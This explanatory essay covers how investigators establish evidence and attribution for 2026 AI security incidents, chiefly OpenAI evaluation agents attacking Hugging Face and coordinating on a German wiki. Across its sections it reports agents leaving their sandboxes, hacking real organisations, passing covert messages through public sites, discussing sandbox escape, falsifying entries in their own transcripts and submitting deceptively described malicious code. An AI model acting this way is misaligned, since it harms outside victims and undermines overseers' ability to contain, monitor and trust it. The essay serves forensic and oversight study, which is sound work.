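# Evidence and disclosure in reporting AI security incidents

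## What a report of an AI security incident asserts

An AI security incident is an event in which an AI system gains unauthorised access to computers, helps someone else gain it, or takes unauthorised action on them. The term also covers break-ins at companies that develop AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI systems had acted against real organisations or people on the internet during tests. Victims, outside researchers, journalists and a state attorney general have also published accounts. The accounts differ slightly on what happened, and much more on why it happened and who should be held responsible.

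### Models, agents and tests

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 come up often in the 2026 cases. The developer is the company that trained the model, but someone else may be running it when things go wrong. In July, for example, AISI was running agents built on both of those models when the agents went beyond their instructions. A report therefore needs to state separately who developed the model and who was running it.

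An agent is a model that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps. It runs a command, reads the output, picks the next command, and can continue this way for a day or more. Developers run agents in large numbers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the experiments behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, launched tens of thousands of them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the report with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

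An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, often before release. The usual format in cybersecurity is capture-the-flag, in which testers hide a piece of secret information on another machine and tell the agent to break in and fetch it, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. Testers often switch off some safeguards to measure the most the model can do. An agent that attacks a computer during such a test may be doing exactly what it was told to do, and the problem arises when it attacks a computer outside the test. In the Hugging Face case, the Californian broadcaster KQED noted that the models had been told to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the test or break into another company.

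A sandbox is a computing environment that engineers wall off from other systems and, usually, from the internet. The word "escaped" fits only some of the 2026 incidents involving sandboxed agents. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models went through a connection that someone had left open by mistake. The agents in AISI's *Incident Report* did not escape, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access.

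The transcript is the stored record of one agent's run, including its instructions, reasoning text, actions and their results. The reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts, is called its chain of thought. This text may omit whatever actually drives the model's behaviour, so it can mislead readers who treat it as a candid account.

### Three kinds of incident

Some reports assert that outsiders breached an AI company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), for example, reports that the company had found an intruder in its production systems with access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face is better known for hosting models than for training them, but a developer announcing a break-in would have to establish the same facts.

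Outsiders can also misuse a developer's model without breaking into its computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such cases are now routine enough that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts eight months of them into seven areas of harm, including fraud and surveillance.

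In the cases that drew the most attention in 2026, AI agents acted outside their bounds with no human attacker involved. The agents were run by their developer, or by a tester with the developer's help. The main example is again the Hugging Face breach. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its own models under evaluation, so the incident was both an outside breach of Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to contain its agents.

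A developer that reports misuse is giving evidence against a customer. A careful reader will want more corroboration when the developer reports on its own agents, because it is then giving evidence about itself.

### Six levels of claim

A sentence about an incident can assert an event, an actor, an action, a state of mind, a cause or responsibility. Proving one of these does not prove the next.

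> On 3 March a dental-supplies firm finds that someone has copied 600 customer records from its database. Three weeks later a developer, Company D, announces that one of its AI agents copied them during a test, and that the test's prompt described every machine the agent could reach as fictional. A contractor had built the test and left it connected to the internet.

| Level | What someone might write | What further evidence the claim needs |
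|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone copied 600 records on 3 March. | The firm's own access logs. |
| Actor | An agent running Company D's model copied them. | The firm's logs give a time and a network address. Tying those to Company D takes its run records, or outside traces that point to it and to nobody else. |
| Action | The agent guessed a weak password and downloaded the table. | Knowing whose agent it was leaves the method open. An investigator has to match the transcript against the firm's logs. |
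| State of mind | The agent took the database for part of the test. | An agent that recognised a real company and carried on could have typed the same commands. The reasoning text helps, and so do reruns that change the clues and check whether the behaviour changes. |
| Cause | It happened because the contractor left the connection open. | The agent's mistake does not explain how it reached the firm. This takes configuration records and a comparison with runs under other conditions. |
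| Responsibility | Company D should have checked, and owes the firm compensation. | Contracts, law, normal practice in the industry, and what Company D's staff knew beforehand. |

Reports can get even the top row, the event itself, wrong. In spring 2026, AI agents began using a German programmers' wiki as a message board. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates their first posts to 24 May. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries, and both of its entries on the episode misdate the start. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts it in May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024.

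A security researcher and OpenAI disagreed about how to describe the agents' action on the same wiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters story by Seetharaman and Satter, quoted the researcher, who regarded the agents' tampering with the site as attempted hacking. OpenAI reviewed the material and rejected that description. Settling this would require a definition of hacking as well as a record of the edits.

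Causes are even harder to establish, because an incident can have several at once. AISI listed a difficult task, open internet access, monitoring not built for the purpose, and prompts that in some runs wrongly implied the task had no permitted solution. It also noted that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The faulty prompts therefore can't be the full explanation, and even a detailed account of a single run could not have shown this.

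Claims about who is responsible for an incident can end up in court. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable", NPR reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI announced in July that its models carried out the attack, so the dispute is over what the company owed the public. The state's claim remains an allegation until a court rules on it.

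An investigator can reach a conclusion at one level without settling all the others. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the state's main accusations, which are that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. All of these concern the company's conduct, so a judge could decide them without settling what the agents took to be real.

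### How sure, and how soon

Anyone who reports an incident has to work out how strong the evidence must be before they assert something, and who must tell whom and when.

The legal deadline for reporting an incident can expire long before the investigation ends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main deadlines. Under California's SB 53, a developer of the most advanced models has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's AI Act, the limit for a "serious incident" is 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

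Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses, while the EU's definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions, so such an event belongs in the database but would probably fall outside the EU's definition. Definitions also affect totals. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents under test had slipped out of its control more than 80 times, while the public heard of only 27 cases. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many, so readers need to know how each side counted to interpret those figures.

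Disclosing an incident quickly makes errors more likely, but a report can limit them by leaving uncertain claims for later. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, told its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July, writing that Claude had "believed" the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on what the model had written, and attributed the error partly to its wish to disclose quickly. AISI published just as quickly, a week after discovering its incident on 28 July, but said that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic could have kept to its timetable by publishing the event, the actor and the actions, and leaving claims about belief for later.

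A developer can also fail by saying nothing. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, but OpenAI maintained that it had disclosed the relevant incidents. If the sources are right, the company had enough evidence to say something and chose to wait.

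### Why AI incidents are hard on both counts

The developer that ought to tell the public about an incident usually holds the records, and is often the only party that knows the incident happened. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. If Anthropic had not searched its own files, there might have been no report to check. The METR and Redwood investigators had unusually good access at OpenAI, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they could not query the main model involved or pull data from the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what they published.

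AI agents also generate a great deal of text about their own conduct, and some of it is false. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, agents had faked the record of some of their own actions, though only in small trials that were easy to spot. The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they used AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that the researchers did not think the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. The volume of text also slows disclosure. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

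An incident can also involve systems shared by several organisations. Anthropic wrote the prompts for its tests, a company called Irregular supplied the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two left the internet connection open. AISI's case involved two developers' models, a government laboratory and GitHub, the code-hosting service where an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public project. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single organisation can see every sign of harm when the signs are spread across partners, cloud providers and customers. Even if each organisation describes its own part accurately, the public can still lack a full account, and it may be unclear which organisation should warn the victim.

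### The main disclosures of 2026

- 21 July: OpenAI names its own models as the intruder at Hugging Face.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests.
- 4 August: AISI reports that agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations.
- 26 August: the METR and Redwood investigators publish their findings on the Hugging Face attack.
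- 4 September: four researchers link the activity on the German wiki to OpenAI's agents, and Reuters reports it the same day.
- 9 September: Anthropic revises its July account and adds a fourth incident.
- 16 November: California's attorney general sues OpenAI.

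## What logs and transcripts can prove

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack have worked mainly from four kinds of record: the agents' transcripts, OpenAI's server and network logs, Hugging Face's logs, and files the agents left on public websites. Different parties hold these records, and some records support stronger claims than others.

| Record | Who controls it | Claims it supports best | Main weakness |
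|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The developer, or whoever ran the agent | Actor and action. The reasoning text also bears on state of mind. | The agent may have altered parts of them. |
| The developer's server and network logs | The developer | Actor, and cause, since they can show how traffic got out of the sandbox | They record requests and connections, seldom their purpose. |
| The victim's logs | The victim, or a forensic firm it hires | Event and action | They rarely identify the model or the number of agents. |
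| Files in public places | The website's owner, though anyone can copy them | Action, and sometimes actor | A posted script may never have run, and pages disappear. |

Hugging Face based its first disclosure, on 16 July, on more than 17,000 logged events. It could describe how the intruder got in and moved between clusters of servers, but could not name the model. It left open whether someone had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company had good evidence of the event and the intruder's actions five days before the public learned who the actor was.

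Claims about responsibility often also need the alerts, tickets and messages that show what a developer's staff knew. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert of 27 June about suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents had improvised a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, a decision that would not appear in any agent's transcript.

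### Handling digital evidence

Digital forensics has a few standard rules, all meant to let a stranger check the evidence later.

Investigators preserve evidence early because computers routinely overwrite old logs and the people repairing a breached system erase more. By early July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Artifactory, the internal store they installed software from, and were using it to pass messages. OpenAI writes that it took the store offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. It told Wijk and colleagues that it switched to a fresh installation on 6 July, which erased the agents' earlier messages. Both statements can be true if the preserved storage still holds those messages. But the METR and Redwood investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so they relied mostly on OpenAI for what happened in June.

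Timing also affected their copy of the board that the agents set up next. OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed anything important, since every deletion attempt they saw had failed, but they could not rule it out. A copy from 13 July, when the attack ended, would have removed much of the doubt, but only routine automatic copying could have produced one, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until a week later.

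Once investigators have a copy, they record its hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing one letter of a transcript changes its hash, so anyone who holds the original hash can tell whether a later copy is identical. Someone other than the developer needs to hold it, because the developer could otherwise alter the file and replace the hash with a new one. A hash also can't show whether the file was accurate when it was hashed. If an agent falsifies an entry before the developer hashes the file, later copies with the false entry will still match the hash.

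A chain of custody records who held the evidence, when they held it and what they did with it. It matters most when the holder has an interest in the result. OpenAI collected and selected the material for the METR and Redwood study, and attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than comparing the transcripts with hashes recorded on the day the agents ran.

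The most valuable rule for AI incidents is probably to find a second source that the suspect could not have altered. The suspect could be the agent during its run or the developer afterwards. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face found a match that would have been very hard to fake. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's software store. OpenAI could not have copied these details from Hugging Face's public disclosure, which mentioned none of them.

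### The numbers in the METR and Redwood report

The best-known figures about the attack come from Wijk and colleagues. Roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

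The message count comes from the copy of the main board, which held about 20 million entries. Around 1.2 million began with "zz", which the agents used to mark messages, and most of these were fragments of larger files. Reassembled, they came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a smaller number that the investigators could not sort. Someone who counted the marked entries without reassembling them could have reported 1.2 million messages.

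OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can show how the attack worked, but it can't show what share of agents joined in, because it leaves out many that didn't. OpenAI later searched for every run of the evaluation between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board, and found 1,196 transcripts. The two batches overlap and total about 1,300 transcripts.

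Even the wider search covers only agents that encountered the board. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were using it before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The 90% figure is sound for those 533 agents, but a headline saying that 90% of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would be badly wrong.

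To find out whether transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could read only a bit over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 is large enough for this purpose, because if an investigator traces all 100 messages, the true share of messages that can be traced is above 97% with 95% confidence.

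The test starts from the main board, though, so it can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. Agents also used other parts of the software store and passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages within the store. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Their own scans suggest that only a small minority of communication took place outside the main board.

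Dates and times are less certain than the counts. The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could check their method, but 20 is a small sample for a collection this size. The estimates are probably good enough to place a step in the morning or afternoon of 11 July, but less useful for deciding which of two agents acted first. One event appeared to predate the message board. The investigators think this was a mistake, and suggest that a transcript was in the wrong order, a time estimate was wrong or an action was misclassified.

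Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know. These agents probably never submitted their final answers, so the transcripts can't show whether the attack would have achieved its goal.

### What falsified entries do to the evidence

The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were only crude trials. The 7% includes only cases that an automated search detected, and the search missed several that the investigators found in other ways. The figure would also exclude any falsification that left no trace.

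A transcript is still good evidence that a particular agent was running and of the general course of its work, since an agent would have to falsify many entries consistently to misrepresent either. A single entry is much weaker evidence. If a claim depends on one command or its result, an investigator should look for the matching request in the log of the server that received it. Company D's transcript might show its agent guessing a password at the dental-supplies firm, but the firm's own record of failed logins would be better proof. Entries that clear an agent need the same check, because a transcript in which the agent stops at the login page does not prove that it stopped.

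### When AI agents read the evidence

The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that analysed the transcripts wrote well over a thousand pages in six days, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), and Wijk and colleagues write that they had to defer substantially to these agents.

The investigators openly disclose errors by their AI analysts. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Results also depended heavily on how strictly the AI analysts read a question. When the investigators asked how many agents had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts, a strict reading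 gave about 20%, while earlier and looser estimates were around 50%.

The AI analysts also made mistakes in tone. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review it, the second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. Checking dates and totals would not catch this kind of error. Wijk and colleagues worry that their overall picture of the agents may be too charitable as a result, or may make the attack look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

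Some findings by AI analysts are easier to check than others. If an AI analyst reports that an agent posted working credentials on 10 July, a person can check the transcript. The report's finding that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans is much harder to check, because it depends on AI analysts having searched everything and found little. Reading a few examples can't confirm it. Wijk and colleagues warn that their scans could have missed stronger cases. Investigators could measure this risk by planting known examples in the data and counting how many the AI analysts find. Running the same search with a model from another developer would also help.

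Hugging Face used a different model to analyze its own logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. GLM-5.2 can also make mistakes, but it had no part in the attack, and there is less reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol.

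### Hugging Face's own timeline

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) came out on 27 July, a month before the METR and Redwood report, and reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. Hugging Face's accompanying animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July.

According to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered logs from a machine on an outside cloud service that the agents had taken over and used to launch the attack. It then compared the actions in those logs with logs from its own servers. The timeline is therefore only partly based on Hugging Face's own records. Because the agents had full control of the outside machine, they could have changed its logs, so the evidence is most reliable for actions that Hugging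 Face's servers also recorded.

The two reconstructions agree well on timing. Wijk and colleagues place the first successful extraction of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July. The last action in Hugging Face's timeline is at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, between 57 and 58 hours later, which is consistent with Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Activity peaks on 11 July in both reconstructions. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on that day, or 44% of the total, and traffic on the agents' message board was also at its highest.

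Some of the agreement between the published accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because some accounts draw on others. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines, and OpenAI's technical report drew in part on Wijk and colleagues' investigation. A detail that appears in all three accounts may come from a single log entry.

The accounts also differ in what they count. OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", but the transcripts point to about 700. A victim can't easily tell how many agents are behind traffic that arrives through a shared launchpad. More than a quarter of the 17,613 actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got into Hugging Face's servers, so it would be wrong to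 describe all of them as actions inside the company's systems.

More evidence turned up publicly in September. The agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million links on a link-shortening website. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by eight outside researchers, describes how they followed the links and reassembled over 80,000 payloads, most of which were scripts the agents had tried to run. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched material from its own investigation, but it had not known about this list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months. The researchers have published a redacted copy of the data, so other people can check their interpretation without asking either company for access. The payloads are good evidence of what the agents attempted, but only the logs of the machine a script ran on can show whether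 it worked.

### What a developer should keep

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what a report should contain when someone attacks an AI agent. They suggest that the same description could also be used when the agent itself causes the damage. Their list includes the agent's tools and permissions, what it read from and wrote to its memory, the systems it connected to, and which agents delegated work to which. They argue that developers should plan for forensic use from the start instead of trying to assemble evidence after an incident.

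The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems and requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises a slow compromise. Anthropic found its January incident in August, which it could not have done if it had deleted its transcripts after six months.

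A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its later claims about a risky test should keep at least the following:

- every transcript, including those of runs in which nothing seemed to go wrong, with a time for each action from a single shared clock
- server and network logs on a separate system that the agents can't write to, with automatic daily copies
- hashes of the transcripts and logs, which an outside party receives on the day
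- the prompts, permissions and network settings, and the model itself, so that someone can rerun the test
- staff alerts, tickets and decisions, including any decision to let a run continue
- the prompts, model version and raw output of any AI system that analysed the evidence

An archive like this would be worth stealing. Hugging Face's attack logs referred to credentials, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn of data leaks and attacks on the systems that handle incident reports. The developer can safely hand over the hashes immediately, because nobody can read a transcript from its hash, and can keep the files encrypted until an investigator or a court needs them.

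## Tracing activity to a developer from outside

Outside investigators often have to work out whose agents did something without seeing any developer's records. The German wiki case is a good test of how well they can do this, because four researchers published their reasoning before OpenAI confirmed they were right.

After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, worked with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to look for other stray agents on the internet. One of their ideas was to look for websites that accept edits through the kind of request a browser normally uses only to read a page. An agent with permission to read the web but not to post on it could still leave messages on such a site. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, for examples, and it suggested UseModWiki, a wiki program more than 20 years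 old. In late August the search led them to the German wiki, DseWiki, which runs on UseModWiki.

ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that agents left roughly 18,000 posts on DseWiki, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The article also gives a total of nearly 17,000 agent edits, while Reuters reported more than 15,000 and the record that the researchers released contains 14,591 revisions. These figures probably count different things.

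The wiki's operator helped the researchers recover edits from the site's server logs, including pages that a moderator had deleted. The researchers had no information from inside OpenAI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that they could not see the agents' chains of thought and had to make some educated guesses. One of these was that the agents came from OpenAI.

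The first step was to show that the editors were AI agents. The accounts called themselves agents, worked faster than people can, and fixated on technical questions like those developers use in evaluations. A human spammer with a simple script could have matched the speed, but the accounts also adapted. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the accounts made backup copies with names starting "ZZZ".

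The purpose of the test was harder to identify. Ars Technica said it was probably a test of hacking ability. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026), which examines the full record, instead describes timed rounds of questions that required figures from public statistics websites. This account is more convincing because the agents had copied many of the questions onto the wiki.

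### Four clues that pointed to OpenAI

About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The wiki let people choose any name, so a hoaxer could have chosen these. Another developer's agents might also have used them by mistake. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, often introduced itself as ChatGPT after its release in December 2024. Or a customer might have been running OpenAI's models, in which case the names would be accurate about the developer but misleading about who was in charge of the agents.

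The number of similar names is much weaker evidence of who the developer is than it may seem, because newcomers appear to have copied words from earlier names. De Marzo and colleagues studied the 1,201 accounts that took part in the timed test, and found "Open" in 432 of the names and "OAI" in 121. They then compared each new name with those already on the site. When a word appeared in 20% of the last 30 names, about 20% of newcomers used it too. Only 6% of the words in the names had not appeared in an earlier name. A simple model, in which each newcomer copies words from recent names and invents a new one 7% of the time, closely reproduced the pattern. It predicted that 477 accounts would use the most popular word, compared with the actual 432.

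Hundreds of OpenAI-style names could therefore trace back to a handful of early ones. An agent from another company, arriving on 20 June, might well have picked up the same style. De Marzo and colleagues had no log of what each agent read, so they inferred the copying from the pattern of names, though that pattern would be surprising without copying.

The second clue was the network that the edits came from. ICTbusiness reports that about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. But many other companies use Azure too, and anyone with a credit card can rent a machine there. The figure is therefore better evidence that most of the edits share a source than that the source is OpenAI. The other 250 or so edits could have come from human visitors, or from agents using another route, since some messages discussed Tor, a network that hides a user's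 address.

The text of the messages supports the Azure link. In one tip that Willison reproduces, an agent described a sandbox whose filter made an exception for Microsoft's cloud storage. One would expect this of a test running on Azure, but companies other than OpenAI might set up a test the same way.

Third, the wiki's logs showed repeated visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. These would have been hard for a hoaxer to fake, because a visitor normally has to control an address to receive a page sent to it. But the visits don't establish that OpenAI was responsible for what was on the wiki. Its security staff would have good reason to inspect a wiki full of accounts using the company's name, whoever ran them, and a hoaxer could have prompted the visits with an anonymous tip. OpenAI's automated programs for collecting web pages would also leave its addresses in the logs.

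The timing makes the innocent explanations less likely. Nobody had publicly reported on the wiki before 4 September, so any OpenAI employee who visited earlier must have learned of it some other way, most likely from the company's own test records. Seetharaman and Satter place the visits after the episode, while Nolan writes that the agents stopped after visitors linked to OpenAI appeared. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI's staff visited more than once.

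The fourth clue was that the activity stopped. Almost all of the test-related activity fell between 16 and 22 June, with 505 new accounts on the first day. The researchers took the stop as a sign that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. However, the test could have finished, Microsoft could have suspended a customer's account, or a hoaxer could have lost interest. Willison also records a last flurry of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July, which weakens the theory that OpenAI found and fixed the problem in June.

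Anyone who can start thousands of agents can also stop them, so the fact that these agents stopped is weak evidence of who ran them. It is more relevant to what OpenAI's staff knew in June. If the logs recorded a visit from OpenAI an hour before the agents stopped, it would be hard to believe that nobody there had noticed them.

The visits were probably the strongest of the four clues, though the names were the most quotable. Without the visits, the researchers would have had only many agents that ran on a popular cloud service and used OpenAI's name, which someone with enough money could have set up as a hoax.

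### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen. By 5 September it had confirmed that the agents were its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). The company said it had treated the episode as misalignment, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident.

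OpenAI's confirmation is much better evidence than any of the four clues, because OpenAI has the records of its own tests and had no obvious reason to accept blame for somebody else's agents. But it settled only who ran the agents. Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say what it had known about the wiki or when it had found out, so the researchers' interpretation of the sudden stop remains an inference. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

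The researchers' success is encouraging, but it is only one case. Outsiders who name the wrong company may get a denial that nobody believes, or no answer. We don't know how often that happens.

### The finds that nobody has tied to a company

The researchers released their data with their report, and other people started using it within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers, which says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the work lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what agents had posted on the new sites, but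 in most cases couldn't tell which company was running the agents.

On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that six sets of investigators had each looked for more sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found messages on at least 10. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to put the total above 10. Most of them identified the same core group of wikis, text-storage sites and two universities' link shorteners.

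The investigators used several methods, some more reliable than others. Some investigators found identical strings of data on the German wiki and on another site from around the same time. A long string is unlikely to arise twice by chance, so this is good evidence that the same group of agents was active on both sites, although an agent from elsewhere could have copied it. Matching usernames are weaker evidence because agents on the wiki readily copied each other's names.

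Other investigators matched messages by the question they were about. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics for Iowa. Few people would ask such a question, so the messages probably come from the same test. But if two developers used the same test, the question alone wouldn't show which one was running it.

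Nolan wrote that the agents on the new sites were "seemingly built by OpenAI", and for most of them this evidence supports about that much certainty. Reuters attributed the activity to OpenAI more firmly. The company did not directly answer questions about how many sites its agents had used, but it contacted the University of Toronto about "possible activity" on the university's link shortener. This suggests that OpenAI took the possibility seriously in at least one case, but does not confirm that its agents were responsible.

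Releasing the data also made hoaxes easier. Since 4 September, anyone has been able to copy an authentic message from the German wiki and paste it somewhere else. Investigators should give little weight to a matching message unless a reliable log shows it was there before that date.

### How clues multiply, and when they don't

Investigators can combine clues using Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory. For each clue, they estimate how likely it would be if the suspected developer ran the agents, and how likely it would be if someone else did. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio. If the clues are independent, investigators can multiply all of the ratios together:

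odds after the clues = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 ...

Independent here means that, once you assume a particular operator, seeing one clue makes the others no more or less likely.

In this invented example, an investigator finds agents posting on a gardening forum and suspects Company D. Plenty of other people run agents, so she starts with odds of 1 to 20 that they are Company D's, or about 5%. She then makes the following estimates:

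| Clue (all numbers invented) | If Company D ran the agents | If someone else did | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many names mention Company D | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| The posts come from a cloud service Company D uses | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Someone on Company D's network visits before any publicity | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| The posts suddenly stop | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

The ratios multiply to 900, which turns odds of 1 to 20 into 45 to 1. The investigator can now be about 98% sure that the agents belong to Company D.

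But suppose anyone who falsely used Company D's name would also rent machines from the same cloud service, to make the hoax more convincing. Someone else's agents would then show both clues 5% of the time, instead of the 1.5% she gets by multiplying 5% by 30%. Company D's own agents would show both 45% of the time. Together, the clues now multiply the odds by 9 rather than 30, and the final odds that the agents are Company D's drop to 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. The chance that she is accusing the wrong company has roughly tripled, from 2% to 7%.

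The possibility of a hoaxer matters even more if she has no record of any visits. The other three clues would give odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, if they were independent. But because a hoaxer could have produced two of them together, the odds fall to 0.675 to 1, or 40%, and she should think it more likely that someone else ran the agents.

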